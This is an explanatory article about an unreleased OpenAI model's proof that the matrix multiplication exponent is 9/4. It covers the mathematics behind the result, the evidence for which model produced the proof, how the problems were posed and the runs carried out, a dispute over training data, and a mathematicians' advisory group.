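# How OpenAI's AI model produced the proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4

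## The matrix multiplication exponent and what was proved

The matrix multiplication exponent measures how fast the amount of arithmetic needed to multiply two square tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI posted a 111-page paper, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which proves that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The proof was produced by an AI model that OpenAI uses internally and has neither released nor named. The notes to OpenAI's public collection of AI-written mathematics, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, attribute the manuscripts only to "an unnamed internal OpenAI model". For an earlier batch of results, released in October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing effort per result as equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking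 by ChatGPT Pro, the high-end version of its chatbot, and mentions ten published summaries of the model's reasoning. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about the November paper, so nobody outside the company knows what instructions the model received, how long it ran, or what OpenAI's staff did between the question and the finished text. Most of the human work on record was done outside OpenAI, by mathematicians who reworked the October half of the result by other routes and by a group that re-ran the computer check of the November theorem.

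### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To find the entry in row i and column j of the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B, one multiplies row i of A and column j of B entry by entry and adds up the results. This schoolbook method takes n multiplications for each of the product's n² entries, or n³ in all, plus slightly fewer additions. For 2-by-2 matrices it takes eight multiplications, as Pietraho (2022) shows in *Fast matrix multiplication*. The top left entry of the product is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, and the other three have the same form.

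The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω, measures how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices must grow with n. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) defines ω as the infimum of all τ for which some method multiplies two such matrices with O(n^τ) operations. The O hides constant factors, so a method that takes 100·n^2.5 operations counts the same as one that takes n^2.5. The definition uses an infimum because methods might come as close to some power as one likes without any single method reaching it. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 2^ω.

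The schoolbook method shows that ω is at most 3, and ω is at least 2 because any method has to produce n² output entries.

### Strassen's seven products

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight:

```
m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
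m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇      c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄                c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆
```

The entry c₁₂ is the easiest to check. Adding m₃ and m₅ gives a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle terms cancel, leaving the schoolbook formula a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

The identity is not worth using for a single pair of 2-by-2 matrices of numbers, since it saves one multiplication but needs eighteen additions and subtractions instead of the schoolbook method's four. It helps when applied repeatedly to larger matrices. The entries can themselves be matrices, for which order matters, because every product above keeps the a's to the left of the b's and the identity never relies on swapping them. The method cuts each n-by-n matrix into four blocks of half the size, multiplies the blocks with seven products instead of eight, and computes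 each of those products in the same way, down to single numbers. If n = 2^k, this takes k rounds and 7^k multiplications. Because 7^k equals n^(log₂ 7), the exponent is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807, and Chan's (2020) *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* gives the bound as "ω < 2.808". The extra additions do not raise the exponent. From one round to the next, the number of subproblems grows sevenfold while the additions in each shrink only fourfold, so the last rounds dominate and the total still grows as n^(log₂ 7).

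The same argument works for matrices of any size. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) recall in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that an identity that multiplies v-by-v matrices with r products gives ω ≤ log r / log v. To give 9/4, a 16-by-16 identity would have to use 512 products, compared with 4,096 for the schoolbook method. Nobody has an identity this small that gives 9/4, and those that come close are enormous.

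At n = 1,024, which is 2¹⁰, the exponents compare as follows.

| Growth rate | Factor when n doubles | Value at n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| n³ (schoolbook) | 8 | about 1.07 billion |
| n^2.807 (Strassen) | 7 | about 282 million |
| n^2.371 (best bound before September 2026) | 5.17 | about 13.7 million |
| n^2.25 (the true exponent) | 4.76 | about 5.9 million |
| n² (size of the output) | 4 | about 1.05 million |

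The schoolbook and Strassen figures are actual counts of multiplications (Strassen's is 7¹⁰). The others are powers of 1,024 that leave out constant factors, which are huge for the best methods.

### Circuits, bounds and tensors

Any one such method is enough to prove an upper bound on ω, because it shows that a certain growth rate is achievable. Proving a lower bound requires showing that no algorithm can do better, including those that nobody has thought of.

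Defining the exponent requires a definition of an algorithm. The usual choice is the arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and sometimes divisions, each applied to inputs, constants or earlier results. Every operation counts as one step, however large the numbers are, and the outputs must equal the matrix product exactly. The numbers belong to a field, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything but zero. The rational, real and complex numbers are fields, and so is the two-element system in which 1 + 1 = 0. An identity that holds over one field can fail over another, for example because it involves dividing by 2. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a separate exponent for each field.

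Much of the theory uses tensors instead of circuits. A tensor here is a three-dimensional array of numbers that encodes a bilinear task, whose outputs are sums of products of an entry from one input and an entry from the other. The tensor for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices A and B has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, with one dimension each for the entries of A, B and the product AB. A cell holds 1 if its entry of A times its entry of B is one of the terms added to get its entry of AB, and 0 otherwise. Eight cells hold a 1, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method.

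In this picture, three lists of numbers describe each of Strassen's products. The product m₁ uses a₁₁ and a₂₂, uses b₁₁ and b₂₂, and contributes to c₁₁ and c₂₂, so with the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, each of its three lists is (1, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying one entry from each list, in every combination, fills a 4 × 4 × 4 array, and the seven arrays for m₁ to m₇ add up to the 2-by-2 matrix multiplication tensor. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of such simple arrays that add up to it, so the rank of the 2-by-2 tensor is at most seven. Amanov and colleagues define ω directly through rank, as the infimum of all τ for which the rank of the n-by-n matrix multiplication tensor is O(n^τ), and this gives the same number as the definition through circuits. A question about all possible algorithms therefore becomes one about how few simple arrays are needed to build the matrix multiplication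 tensor.

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. OpenAI published a Lean proof that ω = 9/4 for circuits without division. Go Check Yourself rebuilt and re-checked it on 5 December, as reported in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

### From 2.81 to 2.371

After 1969 the upper bounds fell unevenly. Pass credits the scheme behind most of the later progress to Bini, Capovani, Romani and Lotti (1979), Schönhage (1981) and Strassen (1987). They allowed an identity to compute several matrix products at once rather than just one, and to be approximate, with an error that vanishes as a parameter goes to zero. Combining many copies of the identity compounds the saving. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd applied Strassen's version of this scheme, the laser method, to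 a good starting identity and lowered the bound to about 2.376.

Nearly all progress over the next three and a half decades came from refining that work. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered the bound to 2.37286 in 2020. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described their result as both a record and the limit of the method. Further refinements lowered the bound to 2.371339 by 2024 and 2.371177 in 2026, for a total gain of less than 0.005 since 1990.

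Many researchers nevertheless expected the true value to be 2. The evidence was thin. The only known obstacle was the size of the output, and the bounds had kept falling, though slowly. Quanta Magazine traced opinions to "a sense of how the world should be". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, writing the day after the November paper appeared, recalled colleagues who were extremely confident that ω = 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he says he had been sceptical, but only because he knew of no strong argument either way.

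Lower bounds had improved little and were too weak to show that ω exceeds 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, cites Markus Bläser's result that about 2.5n² multiplications are necessary as an example of the best known bounds. This exceeds n² only by a constant factor, which does not affect the exponent. Proving that ω exceeds 2 requires a factor that grows as a power of n. For ω = 9/4, that factor is n^(1/4), which is 5.7 at n = 1,024 and about 178 at n = one billion.

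### The results of autumn 2026

OpenAI's model first improved the upper bound. For matrices of complex numbers, a manuscript from late September 2026 lowered it to below 2.258, and another from 2 October lowered it to 9/4. Both start from identities for multiplying polynomials instead of the identity that Coppersmith and Winograd used. The drop from 2.371 to 2.25 is about twenty-eight times as large as the total drop over the previous thirty-six years.

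On 6 October, OpenAI published the 9/4 bound on GitHub as part of a collection that TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts at 722 manuscripts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists the bound among forty groups of results in theoretical computer science alone, along with results on the Unique Games Conjecture and on multiplying integers.

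Within five weeks, outside researchers had re-proved the bound and extended it. Amanov and colleagues gave a version for every field on 22 October. On 30 October, Pass gave an explicit algorithm for integer matrices, whereas OpenAI's argument had shown that suitable algorithms exist without constructing them. On 9 November, Doğan and colleagues published another proof for every field, using a different main tool. All of these results concerned the upper bound. Amanov and colleagues also showed that no combination of the ingredients of OpenAI's proof can give a bound below 9/4, but they did not rule out a better bound by other methods.

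The paper of 24 November closed the gap by proving that ω = 9/4 over every field. The new part is the lower bound, which the model proved by contradiction: an algorithm with a smaller exponent would allow a certain other computation to be done with less work than it requires. Maier also reports that, for every n ≥ 2, any circuit for the n-by-n product needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions in total, however many additions it uses. At n = 1,024 that is about 2.97 million. The minimum is twice as high for bilinear algorithms, which like Strassen's only multiply combinations of entries of A by combinations of entries of B, so they need at least the 5.9 million products shown in the table above. The general circuit bound is stronger than Bläser's older bound of 2.5n² only when n is greater than 625.

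The theorem also refutes a broader conjecture, made by Strassen in 1994, that all "tight" tensors can be computed in the long run with as few multiplications as their dimensions permit. The matrix multiplication tensor is tight, so the conjecture would have implied ω = 2, and Faisal lists it among those the theorem refutes. Aaronson was struck that the answer is a rational number, and more so that the model could prove any lower bound above 2. He had never expected that to be much easier than settling the best-known open problem in his field by proving P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

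Pass's algorithm takes O(n^(9/4+γ)) operations for any γ above zero, and the lower bound is a constant times n^(9/4). The value of ω alone does not determine whether some method reaches n^(9/4) or every method needs an extra, slowly growing factor. Maier points out that researchers state the running times of many graph and linear algebra algorithms in terms of ω, and the theorem gives those running times a definite value.

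None of this makes software faster. The exponent describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows as n increases without limit, and it ignores everything else that takes time on a real chip. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", the field's word for a method whose hidden constants are so large that it would be faster only on inputs far larger than any computer will ever hold.

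## Which OpenAI model found the proof

The author line of the November paper reads only "OpenAI", as Faisal notes, and gives no model or version. The best evidence of which model proved ω = 9/4 is what OpenAI wrote about other mathematical results in September and October 2026. Those statements point to an internal model that the company was training from 28 August and used that September to solve a famous problem about fluids. The last statement came seven weeks before the November paper, so the link between that model and the lower bound is an inference.

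### The model behind the September and October results

When OpenAI published solutions to ten open mathematical problems in August 2026, it did name the model it had used. Its announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, credited the solutions to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". OpenAI later released that model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. A score that high leaves little room to measure improvement in the next model, which makes unsolved problems attractive as a measure.

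OpenAI revealed the next model, without naming it, on 8 September, when it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time, when the fluid starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. Whether a smooth flow can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of a million dollars. OpenAI wrote in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it had used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". In a social media post the same day, reproduced in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company called it a "next-generation model".

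OpenAI gave no scores to support the comparison. It wrote of "unprecedented performance in our benchmarks, including mathematics", but did not say which benchmarks or how large the gap was. The Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence of ability, but it came from a very large run, with about 10,000 agents (running copies of the model, each working on a task over many steps) in the group that found it. It is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the model and how much to the size of the run, since OpenAI reported no run of GPT-6 Astra under the same conditions.

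The same page contains most of what OpenAI has disclosed about the training. The company wrote that it had been training the new model since 28 August, and that training was continuing and performance still improving. It set the model to work on the Millennium problems on 1 September, four days later. Training a large model from scratch usually takes much longer than that, so 28 August may be when OpenAI began further training of an existing model. OpenAI did not say whether it started from an existing model, and it did not give the new model's size or describe its training data.

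During the run, OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version of the model as soon as one became available, so at least two versions worked on the fluid problems within a week. When OpenAI says "the model" in later announcements, it may mean any of a series of versions with the same origin.

On 6 October OpenAI credited the results in its release to an "internal frontier model" and linked those three words to the Navier–Stokes page. The release included the proof that ω is at most 9/4, listed as number 107 among the groups of results in the repository's catalogue. OpenAI therefore attributed the upper bound to the Navier–Stokes model, though only as part of a large collection. It did not say which version of the model had found which result. The first matrix multiplication manuscript dates from late September, about three weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof. If training had continued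 in between, the version that found the upper bound was newer than those that had worked on Navier–Stokes.

### What ties the November paper to that model

On 24 November OpenAI added nine manuscripts to the repository, including the paper that proves ω = 9/4. The next day, 凤凰网's Chinese news report *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026) summarised the repository's description of its contents. The repository then held 730 manuscripts in 375 series, which OpenAI described as mainly the work of one unreleased internal model. OpenAI said the manuscripts came from tests of the model's ability on open research questions, and that readers should treat them as "raw research data" rather than finished papers.

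This description is the main link between the November paper and the model of September and October, because it covers both old and new manuscripts and mentions one model. Maier also treats the November paper as part of the same collection as the October results. But the word "mainly" leaves room for exceptions among the 730 manuscripts, and OpenAI may have written most of the description in October and changed only the totals when it added the new papers. Press accounts of the paper, such as Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026), don't include the model's name or version number either, and there is no public record of an OpenAI employee identifying the model.

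The simplest reading is that the same model produced both halves of the result. OpenAI already had that model and had used it on matrix multiplication. The company also added the new paper to the existing repository without announcing a different source. If a new system had proved the lower bound, OpenAI would have had some reason to say so, given how it had advertised the new model in September. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI published hardly anything about how the November paper was produced.

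A later version of the same model seems at least as likely. Eleven weeks passed between the Navier–Stokes announcement and the November paper. At the start of that period, OpenAI had described the model as still improving, and it had switched to a newer version within days during the Navier–Stokes run. If OpenAI kept updating the model this way, the version that proved the lower bound had more training than the one that proved the upper bound. OpenAI's October figures for computing effort would then not apply to November, even though both versions are called the "internal model".

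OpenAI may also have combined several models, as it did in September. The new model's agents searched for the proof then, while OpenAI's coding assistant Codex gathered the most useful ideas from the different groups and GPT-6 Astra wrote the version that a computer could check. The word "mainly" in the repository's description would fit such a division of labour, but it would fit equally well if one model had written most of the manuscripts from start to finish and another had written the rest. The three possibilities overlap, since a newer version of the internal model could have worked alongside other models.

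### Release status and the public models

OpenAI said in its October announcement that it was "working to responsibly release the model that produced these results", but gave no date. In September, by contrast, it had written that it was concentrating on understanding the model and would use what it learned to guide and pace further advances. It had also presented the fluid proof as a sign of what to expect from "upcoming models", without promising that this model would be one of them.

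OpenAI had not released the model by the time of the November paper, according to the repository's description, which 凤凰网 reported on 25 November. Faisal still called it unreleased in an article of 5 December. Until OpenAI releases it, nobody outside the company can test it on the matrix multiplication question, and mathematicians have objected to research that depends on private models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two weeks before it wrote that it was still working towards releasing the model behind the October results, so neither can be that model. GPT-6.2 Astra was public by late November. By the same reasoning, it is a different model from the one that wrote most of the collection, if the repository's description was up to date when the new papers were added.

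It is less clear how the internal model compares in ability with GPT-6.2 Astra. In early September, before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, OpenAI called the internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may have closed some of that gap, but the internal model may also have improved. The two could even be related, for instance if OpenAI used the internal model's output to train GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI does not address this in its statements about its mathematics releases.

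### The dispute over training data

The Navier–Stokes proof also led to an argument about what the model had learned from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they spent almost a year on the project, made heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and of Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. In Codex they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. They showed that a flow obeying the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on it. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Scientific American reported that mathematicians widely saw a breakdown in the Euler equations as a step towards the full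 Navier–Stokes problem.

OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that it started its own effort partly because of those rumours. It later realised that they traced back to Buckmaster and Alpöge. The two sides disagree about who made first contact. OpenAI wrote that it approached the pair to offer a joint announcement after finishing and checking its proof on 6 September. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's published statement, the mathematicians contacted OpenAI after hearing that it knew of a breakthrough, and learned that a team there was working on a related problem in a similar way.

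Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and Buckmaster then asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI replied that the model had not searched through users' data. Buckmaster asked again about training and, by his account in the passage Willison quotes, received no reply.

OpenAI gave a partial answer in its announcement of 8 September. It wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from that use had done so. De-identified data are records with the details that identify a person removed, which would leave a proof idea intact.

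OpenAI denies outright that agents opened the drafts while they worked on the problem. The concession concerns a different route, in which the drafts could have entered the material used to train a model, which might then have produced similar ideas without any agent opening a file. The dates allow for this, since the breakthrough came thirteen days before the start of training that OpenAI gives, but they do not show that it happened. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the model again without the drafts and see whether it still found the proof. It would probably have to do this several times, because two runs of the same model can turn out differently. That would be enormously expensive, and outsiders cannot attempt it.

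OpenAI's main argument for independence was that the proofs differ. Its agents had solved the Euler problem without an outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved it with one. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told a press briefing that the model had reached its Euler result by totally different means. OpenAI then gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, so the later proof started at least partly from the company's own work. The argument is weaker for the Navier–Stokes proof itself. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the method he and Alpöge were using on the full problem, and Scientific American reported that OpenAI's solution followed a similar method. This similarity does not prove copying, because specialists who know the same literature often try the same approach, but it means the difference between the Euler proofs cannot establish that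 the Navier–Stokes proof was independent.

The two sides also disagreed about credit. OpenAI offered to wait until Buckmaster had published, or to let him write a paper about its result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. The company acknowledged in its announcement that the pair had been first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the larger question was whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

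There is no public record of a similar complaint about the matrix multiplication results. Maier, who went through the weak points of the evidence for the November theorem, raised the scope of the computer check and the lack of outside review but did not mention training data. The order of events also differed, since the outside proofs of the upper bound described earlier all appeared after OpenAI's, and no one has come forward with an earlier draft of the lower bound. OpenAI's reservation about de-identified data would still apply to any researcher who had worked on matrix multiplication in Codex, if OpenAI handled those sessions the same way.

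## How the problem was posed and the model was run

OpenAI's October release contained the proof that ω is at most 9/4. For that release, OpenAI gave its model thousands of open problems, and in nearly every case one agent received one problem in one prompt. No comparable account exists of the run that produced the lower bound in November. That run may not have followed the October procedure, since OpenAI had worked very differently in September, when it put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes equations and steered them as they worked.

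### From the list of problems to the manuscripts

The October results started from a list of about 4,000 problems, a figure that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, takes from the notes in OpenAI's public repository. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who drew up the list or how, but its length suggests that someone had a program or a model collect the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe the entries as major open problems. By their count, the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank highest in all of mathematics.

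The value of ω belongs on any such list, but the wording of the entry matters. Unlike a conjecture, which is either true or false, ω could be posed as several different problems: finding a better upper bound than 2.371, proving that ω = 2, proving that ω is larger than 2, or finding the exact value. If OpenAI asked only for a better upper bound, the model completed the task in October. If OpenAI asked for the exact value, the upper bound was only half the answer. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of the proofs come with the prompts used, and it is unclear whether the proof of the 9/4 bound is one of them.

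Constantin reports that OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, makes the slightly weaker claim that this was true of "most results". Taken literally, this means that nobody divided the problem into steps for the agent, told it halfway through which idea looked promising, or gave it other agents' findings. The claim would still be true if OpenAI had given the same prompt to several fresh agents and published only the one success.

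OpenAI gives the average effort per result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This is an amount of computing, so an agent could have used it up in less than three hours or spread it over a longer period. Leech and colleagues convert it, very roughly, into 1 to 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI did not say whether the average includes failed attempts or the work of translating proofs into Lean.

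The model's output filled 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 families. One family, for example, concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists one paper in this family that proves the conjecture and others that prove, by separate, direct arguments, that particular problems are hard to approximate. One of these problems is Max-Cut, which asks how to divide a network into two parts so as to cut the most connections. The papers listed first in this family are all dated 23 September.

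According to Constantin, OpenAI named two results that departed from the standard procedure. One is a zero-free region for the Riemann zeta function, a part of the complex plane where the function never equals zero, which bears on the Riemann hypothesis. A person edited the write-up of this result to make it easier to read. The other is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties. The conjecture concerns which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind, and CM abelian varieties are a class of such shapes with unusually many symmetries. Constantin does not say how the procedure differed for this proof.

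Matrix multiplication is not one of the two exceptions, so the 9/4 upper bound probably came from one agent given one prompt. But the bound fell in two steps, first to below 2.258 and a few days later to 9/4, so each manuscript may have had its own prompt and agent. The second agent may also have received the first manuscript as a starting point. If it did, the phrase "a single prompt" would be accurate but would leave out the manuscript, which was the most useful part of that prompt.

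### Why the counts do not give a success rate

Leech and colleagues compare the 9.3% rate (372 out of 4,000) with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, and still find the lower figure "insanely impressive". Both percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how hard the problems were, and the two sets may have differed greatly in difficulty.

The 9.3% also mixes units, since it divides 372 families by 4,000 problems. The Unique Games family alone covers several questions that specialists had treated as separate. The list of 4,000 may have included each of them, in which case one family would account for several successes. Two entries on the list could also have been versions of the same question.

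According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI says that 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved and that special cases are solved in another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 5.9% of 4,000. An upper bound on ω fits neither category well, because it neither determines ω nor settles a special case. In October, the 9/4 bound was known only to improve on the record, so anyone counting solutions then would have had to guess how much of the problem it solved. The November paper showed that 9/4 is the exact value.

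Errors also reduce the count. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which they regard as normal for mathematics at this level. They say 42% of the results, or about 156 of the 372, have a complete Lean proof.

The number of attempts per problem is also missing. Solving 372 problems with one try each would be a much stronger performance than solving them with fifty tries each. The number of attempts can't be worked out from the three-hour average, because OpenAI gave that average per result, not per problem attempted. If each of the 4,000 problems had taken as much computing as the average result, the project would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million at the rates Leech and colleagues estimate. The 372 successes alone would have cost between about $37,000 and $372,000.

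The 9/4 bound was one of hundreds of successes among 4,000 problems, most of which produced nothing that OpenAI published. This makes it less likely that the company had a special reason to expect progress on ω. The low average cost per result also understates what it took to get the results, since nobody could have known beforehand which few hundred problems would produce them.

### The ten reasoning summaries

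OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, the same ten that come with prompts. Models of this kind write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, while they work on a problem, and it can be much longer than the finished proof. The repository folder is called "reasoning traces", a name Leech and colleagues consider spurious because the files are compressed summaries of the model's attempts, not the original text.

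One of the summaries belongs to the Unique Games family. Its file name refers to hardness at the threshold of the basic semidefinite program, a standard method for finding approximate solutions. This suggests the summary covers only one line of work in the family.

It is not clear whether another of the ten summaries covers the 9/4 bound. If OpenAI had picked ten of the 372 families at random, the chance would be under 3%, but it more likely picked prominent results, and this one was prominent. A summary would be useful because a finished proof usually leaves out how its author found it. A summary could show whether the agent began by refining Coppersmith and Winograd's method, as specialists had done for decades, when it turned to polynomial multiplication instead, and whether it took that idea from an existing paper.

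A summary would still be weaker evidence than the chain of thought itself, because whoever writes it decides which dead ends to leave out, and leaving them out can make the search look more directed than it was. TechSpot points out that the ten summaries cover only a small share of the published work, and that researchers cannot fill the gaps by rerunning the model because they have no access to it.

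### The Navier–Stokes run

Almost every part of the October procedure differed from the one OpenAI had used a month earlier on the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI started the earlier run with all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few other important ones. According to OpenAI, the agents in that run worked in groups and could message others in their group, run code, and read a stored copy of the internet.

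The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Proving version A or B would show that smooth flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so that it did not have to choose one answer in advance.

OpenAI also gave the agents some "easier" problems, including the Euler problem without an outside force, which nearly 100 agents settled in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and prompted them with the Euler result. If work on the Euler problem started at the same time as the rest, about 38 hours were left for the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes.

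During the run, the researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex to combine the best ideas from each. Dan Roberts, a researcher at OpenAI, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The group that found the proof had received such guidance. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

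| | Navier–Stokes, September | Typical result, October |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | about 10,000 at once in the successful group | one |
| Prompts | several rounds, with new material added | one |
| Time | about 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | not published |
| Tokens | about 130 billion written | very roughly 1 to 20 million |
| Cost | "millions of dollars" | very roughly $100 to $1,000 |

According to Axios, OpenAI executives gave reporters the cost in the first column. The token and dollar figures in the second column are estimates by Leech and colleagues, who conclude that the October average rules out groups of 10,000 agents. It rules out even one group of that size, because 722 manuscripts at 20 million tokens each would total about 14 billion tokens, a ninth of what the agents wrote for Navier–Stokes. The average still allows for a few results that took a hundred times as much computing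 as the rest, and the 9/4 bound could be one of them.

The two procedures look more alike per agent. The 130 billion tokens divided among 10,000 agents come to 13 million each, within the range estimated for one October result. So an October agent may have done about as much work as one member of the Navier–Stokes group, but it worked alone, and no one passed it ideas. The October results are therefore better evidence of what the model can do by itself. The September run shows how much computation OpenAI is willing to use on a problem it considers important enough.

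### What is known about the November run

The lower bound could have come from either kind of run, or from something in between. OpenAI made its statement about single prompts and single agents seven weeks before the November paper. The statement describes the October papers, and no source extends it to the November one.

No prompt for the November paper is public, so readers cannot know what OpenAI asked for or how much the request helped the model. If OpenAI asked it to determine ω, the model had to work out for itself that the answer was not 2. A request to prove that ω is greater than 2 would have given it that fact, and a request to prove that ω is at least 9/4 would have given it the answer, leaving only the proof.

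It is also not known whether a person asked for a lower bound. By late October, Amanov and colleagues had found that OpenAI's ingredients could give no bound below 9/4. That would have made a mathematician wonder whether 9/4 was the true value, which was a reason to ask for a lower bound. OpenAI could also have reached the question without suspecting this, by splitting the problem as it had split Navier–Stokes, with some agents trying to prove that ω = 2 and others that ω is larger.

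It is equally unclear what role the October result played. A proof that ω is exactly 9/4 needs both an upper and a lower bound, and OpenAI had had an upper bound of 9/4 since early October. Putting that manuscript into the prompt would have been an obvious step, and the company had done something similar in September, when it gave the agents working on Navier–Stokes their colleagues' result on flows without viscosity. If the November agents could read a recent copy of the internet, they might also have found the October manuscript, or the outside proofs that followed it, on their own, but OpenAI has not said whether they had such access. Go Check Yourself lists the November paper as family 379 and the upper bound under family 107. Listing them as different results would fit a fresh prompt, but it could equally be a matter of filing.

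The number of agents and the amount of computing used are not public either. The 111-page paper and its Lean proof together probably took more computing than the average October result. But a proof's length is a poor guide to the effort of finding it, since a model can find a short argument after a long search, or write a long one quickly once it has the main idea.

The model probably found the proof in the seven weeks between 6 October and 24 November. If OpenAI had already had the lower bound on 6 October, it would have had a strong reason to include it in the release, because the bound would have turned a new record into a complete solution. OpenAI has also not disclosed whether agents had already tried and failed to prove a lower bound in September, though a list of the 4,000 problems with their exact wording might show this.

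### The advisory group's guidelines

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) had asked OpenAI for most of this information eight weeks before the November paper appeared. The group consists of nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of the members about forming an external advisory board, but they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to set up an independent group instead.

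Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, traces OpenAI's approach to an open letter from mathematicians, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. TechSpot reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed it. Hairer writes that AGMAI's members are unpaid, that nobody else takes part in their conversations, and that they have signed nothing limiting what they may say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

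The group's task was to advise OpenAI on how to release many results that the company had announced without details. The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. The resulting guidelines, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, are dated 29 September 2026. They begin with a request that AI companies "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", and then set out what the companies should do if they continue.

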